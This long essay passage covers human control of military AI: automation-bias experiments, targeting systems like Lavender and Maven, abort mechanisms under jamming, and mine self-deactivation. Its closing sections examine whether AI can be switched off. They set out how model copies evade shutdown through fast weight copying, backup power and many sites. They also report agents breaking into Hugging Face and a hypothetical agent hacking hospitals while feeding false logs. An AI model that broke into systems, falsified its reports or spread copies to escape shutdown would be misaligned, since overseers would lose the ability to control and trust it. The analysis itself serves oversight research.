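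So future officers followed the machine into error less than half as often as other people their age. Kahn and colleagues think military education may be the reason, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, they answered three years after the public, and they were much better at recognising the aircraft, with 77 percent correct in practice against 52 percent. Adjusting for practice scores helps account for the gap in recognition skill, but it can't remove every difference between cadets preparing for a military career and members of the public filling in an online survey.

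The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whereas the public ignored this description. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it might be in real life. In the experiment, however, the "well-tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one, so the cadets were trusting a label. A manufacturer's assurances might have the same effect on them.

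The study also measured the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. It reported this in about 45 percent of rounds in both groups, but the figure is doubtful. It counts everyone who received correct advice and did not change their answer, and judging by the number of rounds, this seems to include people who were right from the start. The figure is therefore weak evidence that distrust is a far bigger problem than trust.

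Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. But the participants were cadets, not serving officers, and they recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers and people in mid-career. The advice participants received was also wrong half the time, an error rate no army would tolerate in a real system. This probably makes the results too optimistic, because people have less reason to check a more accurate system. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies.

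### The arithmetic of review

The value of a human check depends on how many errors it catches. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets and 10 percent are wrong. A reviewer who catches one error in five stops 20 of the 100 wrong recommendations and lets 80 through.

Even this may overstate what the reviewer contributes. Someone who rejected every fifth recommendation without looking would also stop about 20 errors, along with 180 correct recommendations. The table compares imaginary reviewers.

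| Reviewer | Wrong targets approved | Correct targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Rejects one in five at random | 80 | 720 | 10% |
| Catches one error in five and approves every correct target | 80 | 900 | 8.2% |
| Catches four errors in five and rejects one correct target in twenty | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |

The West Point figure of 8 errors in 100 counts only participants who gave up their own answer for the machine's wrong one. It leaves out those who had made the same mistake before they saw the advice and would also have approved the target, so it understates how many errors cadets would let through. The procedure also helped the participants, since they had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. An officer who sees the recommendation first may never form an independent opinion.

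A second reviewer would catch another fifth of the 80 errors, leaving 64, but only if the two reviewers noticed different things. If both miss the errors because their shared screen doesn't show them, the number stays at 80. For example, a second person in the battery that shot down the Tornado would have seen the same symbol on the screen.

Checking properly also takes time. One person can review 1,000 recommendations in under six hours at 20 seconds each, but needs about 21 eight-hour shifts at ten minutes each. If the software produces 10,000 recommendations rather than 1,000, the reviewers have to catch 92 percent of the errors to keep the number of wrong approvals at 80.

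### Lavender and the strikes on Iran

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described the Israeli system Lavender in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants early in the war. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases.

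The Israeli army denied this. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues also doubt the account's claim that operators had only seconds to decide, citing later reporting by the Washington Post. They think the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence that its commanders had chosen to accept. They do not discuss the error rate.

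If they are right, the most important human decision about Lavender was where to set the threshold. With a lower threshold, Lavender marks more militants and also more people who are not militants. The officer who sets it decides roughly how many mistakes to accept without knowing who will suffer from them, much like the commander in the example of the rocket launchers. Setting the threshold would be a kind of human control, and it would make the commanders more clearly responsible, but it would not mean that anyone had looked carefully at a particular man before the army bombed him. The officers and the army contradict each other on whether anyone did.

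The United States has its own targeting software, the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help find targets. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people using it in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than two thousand people in the 2003 Iraq war.

In 2026 American forces used Maven in the war against Iran. Kahn and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report from March that Central Command relied on it extensively to get information to senior commanders within minutes, which had once taken hours or days. They consider such software a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

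On this account, people still made the decisions, and the software let them do so at a much higher rate. Kahn and colleagues don't give an error rate for Maven's recommendations in Iran or say how many of them officers rejected. Without these numbers, we know that commanders approved the strikes but little about how much their approval added.

### Which remedies work

The UN group's drafts asked states to take measures against automation bias, and the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training. There is some evidence on each of these, but most of it comes from experience rather than controlled tests.

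**Training** has the most support. After 2003 the Army began teaching Patriot crews that the system can be wrong, how to question its classifications, and what had happened in incidents like the two shootdowns. But Hawley found in 2017 that the Army had not made the training much longer and that it moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. Operational tests still produced similar incidents, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley therefore argues for practice on difficult, unfamiliar cases instead of drills. The West Point results are consistent with the idea that education helps. But in the survey of 9,000 people, those with a little knowledge of AI switched more often than those with almost none, so a short introductory course could make matters worse.

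Interface design clearly matters, though it is harder to say how much. A recent review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs make people check the machine's output for themselves. Explanations can backfire if they are too simple or too demanding, especially with users who know little about AI. Thales has added an infrared camera to its Crotale system so that the operator can see whether the object on the radar is a military aircraft or a toy drone. The camera gives the operator information that doesn't depend on the radar's classification, which the crew that attacked the Tornado didn't have.

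More time would probably have saved the Tornado, but experiments have not isolated the effect of extra time. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, participants had less time and also saw less of the aircraft, so either could explain why they relied more on advice. In the field, the attempt to gain time after the Tornado incident contributed to the loss of the F/A-18, because the order to make the launchers ready had an effect in the software that the tactical director did not intend. The Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This prevented further accidents, and no more ballistic missiles came, but Hawley notes that such missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission.

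### Mistakes without the machine

People also shoot at the wrong targets when the machine is right, or when they have no machine to advise them. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter diving towards them. Bode and Watts note that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing.

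Kahn and colleagues go further and say that Aegis had identified the plane as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this. According to Bode and Watts, however, the Pentagon's investigation found that Aegis could not determine types of aircraft and left that to human judgement. Aegis may also have caused some of the confusion. It had automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier, so anyone who looked up the old number would have found a descending aircraft.

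The captain had about four minutes after the airliner appeared on the radar to decide whether to fire. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, received the same data but did not have the Aegis system. Its captain concluded that the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter and held fire. Afterwards the Navy spent seven years on research and redesigned parts of the Aegis display.

A year earlier, the crew of the frigate USS Stark had made the opposite mistake. They watched an Iraqi fighter for an hour without engaging it, and it hit the ship with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Navy then gave captains more freedom to shoot, which was part of the background to the decision on the Vincennes. Reviewers who hesitate more will shoot down fewer airliners by mistake but may lose more ships.

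Patriot's automation had similar benefits. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, at least eight of them successfully, and none caused damage or deaths. Hawley, who had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, still thinks a high level of automation is necessary against large salvoes of ballistic missiles because human operators could not keep up.

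The number of attacks matters as well as the error rate, as in Simpson and Müller's comparison of autonomous weapons and human crews. Suppose officers working without software would pick 100 targets in a week and get 15 wrong. With software and the weak reviewer from the table, they approve 980 targets, of which 80 are wrong. The error rate falls from 15 percent to about 8, so each strike is less likely to hit the wrong target, but more than five times as many strikes do.

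## Stopping an autonomous weapon after launch

A commander who launches a weapon on information that turns out to be wrong may still be able to prevent the strike. Someone can order the weapon to stop in response to news that arrives during the flight, or the weapon can stop by itself at a limit that people set beforehand. The preset limit works without a radio link but can't take account of new information.

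| Way of stopping | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Abort command | A link to the weapon, and an operator who knows that something is wrong | Jamming, hills or buildings block the signal, or it comes too late |
| Time limit | A clock | The situation changes before the time is up |
| Area limit | A position fix and a correct map | Jamming or false satellite signals mislead the weapon |
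| Running out of fuel or battery | Nothing | It may take hours, and the warhead lands wherever the weapon does |
| Self-destruction | A trigger and a charge that both work | The charge fails, or the explosion hurts someone |
| Self-deactivation | A vital part that reliably wears out, usually a battery | The explosive remains, and nobody can tell from outside that the weapon is dead |

Operators can call off some loitering munitions very late in an attack. The operator of IAI's Harop, a relative of Harpy with a camera and a data link, can abandon an attack and send the munition back to circling if it has enough height and fuel left to turn away. Designers also have to encrypt the command, because an enemy who could forge it could disarm every weapon of that type.

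Clocks rarely break, but software can mishandle the time they keep. In 1991, a rounding error in a Patriot battery's timekeeping grew to a third of a second over 100 hours of operation. The system looked for an incoming Scud missile in the wrong place, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers. An error that small would hardly matter to a munition with a one-hour limit. Choosing the limit is harder than keeping time, because the commander has to predict how long the information behind the attack will stay true.

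An area limit depends on the weapon determining its position accurately. Without satellite signals, it can estimate its position from its speed and heading, or compare camera images with a stored map. If the estimate drifts by 2 percent of the distance flown, the error reaches 400 metres after 20 kilometres. That matters little on the open sea, but in a port the naval quay and the ferry terminal could be 400 metres apart.

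A launched weapon eventually runs out of fuel, but no one chooses when or where, so designers often add a self-destruct mechanism. The land version of the Phalanx, which the US Army used to defend bases in Iraq against rockets and mortars, fires shells that self-destruct in the air if they miss. Otherwise they would fall on the people the gun was protecting.

### The radio link and the war in Ukraine

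A jammer drowns out the operator's signal with noise on the same frequencies. Armies widely use jammers against first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies into a target by watching video from an onboard camera. The Modern War Institute cites reports that drones account for two-thirds of Russia's daily losses in Ukraine, so both sides have good reason to jam them.

Designers have to decide what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. If it breaks off the attack, the enemy can stop it with a jammer. If it carries on, the enemy can use a jammer to prevent the operator from aborting the attack. A compromise is to let the weapon finish attacking a target the operator has already picked, but not look for another. The Pentagon's original 2012 directive on autonomy required this of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms.

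Jamming is also one of the main reasons for giving drones autonomy. An article in War on the Rocks cites Horowitz's view that the war has shown the need for AI-enabled weapons where electronic warfare can easily disrupt remote control. The article concludes that without a dependable data link or satellite signal, "the only option" is to make the machine intelligent enough to operate alone.

Over short distances, an army can resist jamming without giving up the abort command. Russian and Ukrainian forces both fly drones that unwind a thin glass fibre behind them. Radio jamming does not affect the fibre, so the pilot still receives video and can turn the drone away. But the spool adds weight and limits the range, and the fibre can snag or break, which rules it out for a munition that circles for hours.

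The case for autonomy rests largely on hit rates. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 paper from a Washington think tank, estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. An army would then need fewer than one and a half drones per hit on average, instead of five to ten. It is unlikely to give that up to keep an abort option that jamming often disables anyway.

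This figure measures only hits, not how often the link failed or whether a person had chosen the target. Accounts of the war differ on whether people chose the targets. The same CSIS paper describes full autonomy as an aspiration and human oversight as still critical in decisions to engage. The Institute for the Study of War (June 2025) likewise found that drones with machine learning generally needed some communication with an operator, who might have to identify the target.

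The Lieber Institute's August 2026 post *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* goes further, calling the requirement that a human approve every lethal engagement "effectively dead" because of the war. The Modern War Institute's *GEOINT for the autonomous battlefield* reports a similar argument by David Petraeus, a retired American general, and Isaac Flanagan. They write that autonomous drones are carrying out missions in Ukraine and the Middle East as jamming breaks the links humans need to control them.

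Some of the disagreement arises because people have different parts of an attack in mind. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* describes a continuum between human control and autonomy in Ukraine. In many attacks, a pilot finds the target and locks the drone on to it, and software flies the last stretch. A drone travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers the final 500 metres in 18 seconds. If the link fails at that point, the pilot loses 18 seconds in which they could call off the attack, but they have just looked at the target. If a drone loses its link on the way to a search area and then picks its own target, nobody has looked at the target. The evidence for the first kind of attack is much stronger than for the second, though the 2025 assessments are old for a technology that is changing this fast.

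Like jamming, supervising several drones at once can prevent a pilot from aborting an attack. The War on the Rocks article also cites a shortage of trained pilots, which autonomy relieves by letting each person handle more drones. If a pilot supervises ten drones and two begin their final approach within the same 18 seconds, the pilot can properly watch only one, even with a perfect link to each.

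The Lieber Institute post proposes making humans responsible for choosing a program and the area where it may run, rather than for each engagement. This area limit has the weakness already described. An enemy that jams the control link will probably jam satellite navigation too, and the drone will then need another way to determine whether it is still inside the permitted area.

### What the rules require

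The idea that a weapon should become harmless once people lose control of it is more than a century old. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines banned drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stopped controlling them. It also banned torpedoes that stayed dangerous after missing.

The GGE on LAWS included a similar measure in its December 2025 draft, under which states should ensure that people can deactivate autonomous weapons "in a timely manner and/or" that the weapons have mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a munition with a timer and no radio would satisfy the measure. So would one with a radio and no timer, even though jamming could make it impossible to stop before its fuel ran out. The draft doesn't define "timely".

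The draft still included the measure in the last week of negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, listed the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon among the parts that states should keep. The ICRC had also urged states to keep the level of detail in the measures on control.

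It is less clear whether the deactivation measure survived the final days. In den Bosch presented a redraft on 3 September and went through the changes to these measures without mentioning deactivation, according to the United Nations transcript. A week after the adoption, In den Bosch told another United Nations meeting that the report specifies how people exercise control and includes "relevant measures", but did not list them. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) does not include deactivation among the several things it names as removed from the final report. Three days earlier, the organisation had asked states to keep the measure, so it would probably have complained if they had dropped it. The measure most likely survived in some form, but none of these accounts confirms that.

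It would not be binding in any case, because the November conference gave no mandate for a treaty. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

The Lieber Institute reports that the United States refused the term "human control" during the March session. But under US Directive 3000.09, a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the intended limits must end it or get further input from the operator. The directive also requires clear procedures for operators to switch a weapon's functions on and off.

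The weapon needs a working link to ask the operator, so under heavy jamming it can comply only by breaking off. The clause is stricter than the UN draft in that it specifies what the weapon must do when it reaches its limits. But the weapon has to detect that it has reached them. When the radar crew in the earlier example drives to the ferry terminal, the munition is still inside its search area, within its time limit and diving at the right model of radar. If the planners set only those conditions, nothing triggers the clause.

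### What landmines show about built-in limits

Mines are the best precedent for weapons that disarm themselves, because a treaty limits how often they may fail to do so. Amended Protocol II to the CCW, adopted in 1996, applies these limits to anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery and to those laid by hand outside fenced, marked and guarded areas.

The protocol requires manufacturers to build such mines so that no more than 10 percent of activated mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, usually a battery that runs down. Together, the two mechanisms must leave no more than one activated mine in 1,000 able to function after 120 days.

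If an army scatters 10,000 mines that just meet this standard, 1,000 may still be live after a month and 10 after four months. The battery has to be more reliable than the self-destruct charge. When the charge fails in one mine in ten, the battery must disarm 99 in 100 of those to keep the share still live at one in a thousand. The 990 mines that the battery has disarmed still contain explosives, and deminers have to treat each of them as live.

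Compliance is hard to judge because the protocol relies on states' own annual reports and has no inspectors. It also allowed states to delay meeting the standards for up to nine years after it entered into force. China and Pakistan did so, which gave them until December 2007.

Field evidence is scarce, but in one case far more mines failed to self-destruct than specified. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces used about 118,000 mines with self-destruct timers of four hours to 15 days. The Pentagon put the failure rate at one in 10,000, which would have left about 12 unexploded. In 2002 the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that a clearance company had found nearly 2,000 in one of Kuwait's seven sectors.

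That is at least 1.7 percent of all the mines used, or more than 160 times the Pentagon's rate. This discredits the Pentagon's figure and the practice of taking such figures from tests alone. It doesn't prove that the mines would have breached the protocol, which did not yet contain these standards. The rate is well under the 10 percent failure rate allowed for self-destruction, some of the mines may never have armed, and many had probably run down their batteries.

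The Ottawa Convention of 1997, which most countries have joined, bans anti-personnel mines even if they destroy themselves on a timer, because a mine whose timer works perfectly still can't distinguish a soldier from a child while it is live. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

A loitering munition is better than a mine in that, even if its timer fails, it comes down when its fuel runs out, which takes hours rather than months. But it can travel to its victims, and like a mine it can leave live explosives behind. If 1,000 munitions found no target and their self-destruct charges failed as often as the protocol allows for mines, 100 live warheads would be left where they fell.

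### When an abort order comes in time

An abort order has to arrive before the strike. Someone must notice the problem and report it to the operator, the operator must decide whether to abort, and the weapon must receive the command and turn away. In a slow search, reporting the problem to the operator usually takes the longest.

Suppose the officer at the port had a munition with a working link, and a scout watching the harbour saw the radar crew leave the quay. The crew needs 15 minutes to reach the ferry terminal and switch the radar on. If the scout's report takes eight minutes to reach the officer, who decides within one, the munition turns away with about six minutes to spare. If the report goes through two headquarters and takes 20 minutes, the munition has already struck, even though the officer has the same abort button. Without a scout, the first warning might be the munition's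 own signal that it had found a radar, and the officer would have only the duration of the dive to abort.

In missile defence, by contrast, the supervisor gets the information at once but has hardly any time to use it. Several of the guns and missile systems that Bode and Watts catalogued can go from detection to engagement in about six seconds. If a supervisor needs five seconds to understand the screen, three to decide and one to press the button, such a system will already have been engaging for about three seconds. In those nine seconds, an anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 2.7 kilometres, so a wrong decision to hold fire could lead to the loss of the ship.

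A supervisor's best chance to prevent a mistake comes before the weapon fires. During a 1996 exercise, a Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing its practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range. Waiting a little longer would have saved the aircraft, but aborting during the burst would probably have been too late.

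Even with a gun this fast, a late abort can end a malfunction before the gun attacks something else, so it protects the second aircraft better than the first. Directive 3000.09 defines a supervised weapon in roughly these terms, as one that lets operators intervene and terminate engagements before unacceptable levels of damage occur.

More time helps only if the operator has independent information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had far longer to decide than a Phalanx supervisor does, but they saw only the computer's mistaken symbol for the aircraft. An abort option adds control when the operator can learn something the weapon does not register, such as the presence of ferry passengers, and can act on it before the strike. Operators have control in name only if they see just the weapon's own classification, have too little time to decide, or have too many weapons to watch.

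Even a good abort option may prevent fewer wrongful engagements than a tight limit on the search area. In the earlier example of a search for rocket launchers, a weapon covering 100 square kilometres made 0.4 wrongful engagements on average. Suppose that an operator would recognise 80 percent of these mistakes in time, but that jamming leaves the link working in only 30 percent of cases. The operator then prevents 24 percent of the mistakes, and the average falls to about 0.3. Reducing the search area to 10 square kilometres lowers the average to 0.04, even without a link. To match that over the larger area, the operator would have to prevent 90 percent of the mistakes.

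The assumption about the link may even be too optimistic, since armies tend to put their jammers near the things they most want to protect, which are also the most likely targets. A commander who expects jamming would do better to rely on a small area and a short time limit, with the abort command as a supplement. But if the radar moves to the ferry terminal and the terminal is inside that area, only the abort command can save the passengers.

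## Whether dependence on power and hardware makes AI switchable

A loitering munition comes down when it runs out of fuel, even if nobody can reach it by radio. Similarly, some claim that people can always switch AI off because it needs electricity, cooling, chips and repairs, which people could stop supplying.

AI depends on power and hardware today, but a system can be switched off only if somebody can stop every running copy of it, not just the copies on one server or in one company's service.

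### The argument since Turing

In a BBC talk in May 1951, Alan Turing said that if machines came to think better than we do, we might still keep them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". He conceded this while arguing that our species ought to feel humbled even so. *Mocking AI Panic*, an article on how Turing made fun of fears about thinking machines, treats the remark as a joke with some common sense in it. In another talk from about that time, Turing said we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

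Turing's computer in Manchester filled part of a room, and none of the few other computers in the world could run its programs, so turning off its power stopped the system.

Politicians still make the argument. Barack Obama joked in a 2016 interview that somebody should stay close to the power cord. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that we "always have something to stop them", such as "a little gear". Obama's version relies on AI's need for electricity, but a device like Trump's gear would be there only if builders included it.

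The industry's accounts of its own power shortages give better support to the premise about electricity. The Blaze quotes Elon Musk as saying at Davos that electrical power is the limiting factor for AI deployment and that companies would soon make more chips than they could turn on. It also cites reports that new data centres in Santa Clara, California, may stand idle for years because the local grid cannot supply them. If a power shortage can keep a data centre from opening, a loss of power can also shut one down. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide or move because it needs land, transformers, cooling and a large grid connection.

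Critics reply that people misjudge where an AI would have to be unplugged. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that turning off a phone does not affect the model that answers on it, because the model runs in a company's data centre. Scribner adds that a powerful system runs on many computers, so it has no single plug.

### Six places to stop a system

People can intervene at several layers, from a single running program to the factories that make the chips. Interventions near the top of the table are usually faster and do less damage, but they depend more on someone knowing exactly what to stop.

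| Layer | Who holds the means | How fast it works | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Whoever runs the software | Seconds | Little, if they pick the right process |
| Server | The data centre's operator | Seconds to minutes | Other work on that machine |
| Site | The data centre's operator | Minutes | Everything in the building |
| Grid connection | The utility or grid operator | Seconds, but backup power may keep the site running for days | Everything in the building, and it can disturb the grid |
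| Network | The site's operator, internet providers and exchanges | Minutes for one link, much longer for all of them | Every online service at the site |
| Chip supply | Chip makers and exporting governments | Months or years | Other buyers' access to chips |

Most "kill switches" that companies now sell or build work on processes. Scribner describes a product by MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt a single request, one agent or a customer's entire account, and then block the passwords and keys the agent needs. OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI monitor now alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and they must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to DW, a bill in the US Congress would similarly have companies disable or throttle technical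 processes, with no physical switch involved.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, describes a similar series of escalating measures and how each could fail. Revoking an agent's passwords fails if the agent has obtained others that nobody knows about. Shutting down the model fails if copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control.

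Turning off a server is easy, but data centre software often treats the shutdown as a fault and restarts the server's work on another machine. Engineers designed it this way so that customers would not notice breakdowns. Unless the operator also cancels the job, it may be running again within minutes.

A data centre's operator can shut down the whole site, including the backup power. Colgan and colleagues imagine a case in which only the operator or its customer could act. A developer licenses a closed model to a medium-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The agent breaks into several hundred organisations, including hospitals, and feeds the firm false logs. The developer has no access to the machines or the adapted agent. The operator could cut the power, but may be unwilling or unreachable.

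Cutting the **network** stops the model from acting outside the building or copying itself elsewhere, and it leaves the machines intact for investigators. However, the model keeps running. A large site also has links to many companies, and Colgan and colleagues note that missing even one is a problem.

Cutting off the **supply of chips** does not stop chips that are already running. Under a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, which Scribner summarises, each chip would have a built-in "operating licence" and would work only while its authorisation was valid. If licences lasted 30 days, for example, the issuer could stop any such chip within a month by refusing to renew its licence, even without knowing where the chip was. Versions of the technology exist, but engineers would have to harden them against tampering, and the countries with access to such chips would have to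 agree to build the technology into all of them. Chips sold before the agreement would still work without a licence.

### Why a site keeps running without the grid

People who talk about pulling the plug usually mean cutting the grid connection, but engineers design most data centres to survive its loss. When the voltage drops, batteries take over almost instantly and carry the load until diesel generators start. Operators commonly store enough fuel for a day or more and can have more delivered by lorry.

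On 22 July 2026, data centres in northern Virginia that were drawing nearly 4,000 megawatts suddenly disconnected from the grid by accident and switched to their own generators, according to PJM (2026), which runs the grid there. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, reports that it was the largest such event in PJM's history. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, compares it to a smaller one in 2024, which the North American reliability regulator investigated. Colgan and colleagues also cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

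The sudden loss of so much demand in the July event left too much power on the grid, and PJM's operators had to deal quickly with spikes in voltage and frequency. They managed it, but officials who wanted to disconnect a very large site would do well to warn the grid operator first.

The closest thing the United States has to a procedure for disconnecting data centres from the grid assumes that they have backup generators. In January 2026, the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) order allowed PJM to direct data centres and other large customers to run their backup generators as a last resort in an electricity shortage. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a further order after PJM applied in June. According to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026), PJM could ask utilities to help bring the generators into use,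 including by disconnecting customers from the grid where the law allows. The aim is to free electricity for homes while the data centres keep computing.

Some AI sites have much less backup power. Training can resume from a saved version of the model, so an interruption wastes time and money but doesn't cut off users. Microsoft said in 2025 that its new AI site in Atlanta would not have on-site generators or batteries for its AI chips because the local grid was reliable enough. Cutting grid power would stop those chips at once, but it would be least effective against sites that serve users around the clock, which is where finished models run.

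### One plug for each copy

AI's dependence on power and hardware doesn't imply that it can be switched off. Each copy of a model depends on some hardware, but there need not be any hardware that all the copies depend on. Similarly, the fact that every person has a mother doesn't imply that one woman is everyone's mother.

How much this matters depends on how much hardware a copy needs. The largest AI training sites now draw around a gigawatt, or a million kilowatts. Nvidia's DGX H200, a server with eight AI chips, draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, about as much as a powerful electric shower. Its chips have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, has 671 billion weights of mostly one byte each, so it needs roughly 670 gigabytes and fits on one of these servers. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would just fit too. Nvidia's next generation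 of this server has more memory and draws about 14 kilowatts.

The site therefore uses about 100,000 times as much power as the server, or about 75,000 times if cooling adds a third to the server's use. An inspector can find a gigawatt site on a satellite picture, but a utility has no obvious way to tell a ten-kilowatt server from other equipment in a workshop or office. Colgan and colleagues make the general point that running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the places that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the places that could have trained it.

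Copying is also quick. Sending 670 gigabytes takes about nine minutes at ten gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a data centre, and an hour and a half at one gigabit per second. If a site had two days of diesel after losing grid power, somebody could send the file more than 300 times over a single ten-gigabit link. Cutting the power is therefore of little use unless someone cuts the network first.

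Suppose that officials have a 95 percent chance of finding and stopping the copies at any one site, and that success at one site doesn't affect the others. If the copies are at five sites, the chance of stopping them all is 77 percent. With 20 sites it falls to 36 percent, and with 100 sites to 0.6 percent. On average, only five of the 100 sites would be left. That would be an excellent result if the aim were to reduce the harm, but someone can make new copies from any one of the remaining sites.

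Bitcoin mining, like AI, depends on special chips and a great deal of electricity. China, which had the largest share of mining, banned it in 2021. The network's total computing power fell by about half within weeks but recovered by the end of the year, as miners moved abroad or carried on in secret. China could switch off the machines it found but could not shut down the whole network. Miners who moved had to ship their machines, whereas an AI model's weights can be sent abroad without any hardware if a suitable server is available there.

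An AI's need for repairs does not guarantee that people can switch it off quickly either. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faults and other unplanned events interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Without technicians, a training run of that size would soon stop. At the same rate per chip, a server with eight chips would be interrupted about once in nine months, and a restart might be enough to fix it. The comparison is rough, because some of Meta's interruptions came from the network between the chips. Still, people who tried to stop a single server by refusing to repair it could wait a year or more.

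### What published weights change

A company that keeps its model's weights secret can stop its service everywhere by shutting down its own processes and telling its cloud providers to do the same. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer shut the model down everywhere. It can delete the file from its own website, but not from the computers of people who have downloaded it, and it has no list of those people. They may also have altered the model and renamed it.

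The person who runs a copy of an open-weight model can turn it off, and so can that person's landlord, electricity company or government. But nobody can stop every copy, so the model as a whole is not switchable, even though each copy depends on power and hardware as much as Turing's computer did.

Most people who run an open-weight model can see what it does and will stop it if it misbehaves. But if someone uses a copy to do harm, or doesn't notice that their copy is acting against their wishes, the authorities would have to find the server running it. They could not ask the developer to withdraw the model, as they could with a closed one.

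Stealing a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them if the thief passes them on. If only one group holds the stolen weights, there may be few places to search, but the owner still cannot switch off the copies that group runs.

In the Brown paper's imaginary case, which falls between open and closed, a developer licenses closed weights for use on someone else's machines. The contract sets out what the customer may do with the model but gives the developer no way to turn it off.

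### RAND's study of the worst case

If a dangerous AI had spread around the world, governments might want to stop it everywhere at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines three ways the United States might try this on its own and at short notice. "Rogue" here means operating outside human control and in ways that neither the AI's developers nor its users intended.

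The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. The electromagnetic pulse induces high voltages in wires, up to about 500 volts in a piece one centimetre long, which may be enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and large computing centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. Each explosion also produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover.

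Other nuclear powers would probably see this as the start of a nuclear war. The pulses might also harm people more than the AI, by wrecking the electricity grid while the AI survived on shielded machines.

The second option is to shut down the internet. The largest network operators could withdraw the routing announcements that other networks use to reach them, but many of these operators are outside the United States. Another target is the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them with headquarters in the United States, run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. If these servers were shut down, lookups would continue for a while from stored copies, but most would fail after about a day. An AI could get around this by using the numerical addresses directly.

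People could also disconnect the internet's physical links. Vermeer counts more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 undersea cables that are in service or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But private links and satellites would remain, and an AI might need far less capacity than the rest of the world.

Even a complete shutdown of the internet would only stop the AI from spreading and coordinating. Existing copies would keep running, and people would have to track them down without the internet. Hospitals, banks and power companies would also have to work without it.

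The last option is to fight the AI with other software. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It might have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have only the machines it had broken into. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they are highly speculative, and an AI with enough freedom to defeat the rogue one might itself escape control.

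Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread around the world. Governments should therefore plan and coordinate before a crisis, and above all prevent one.

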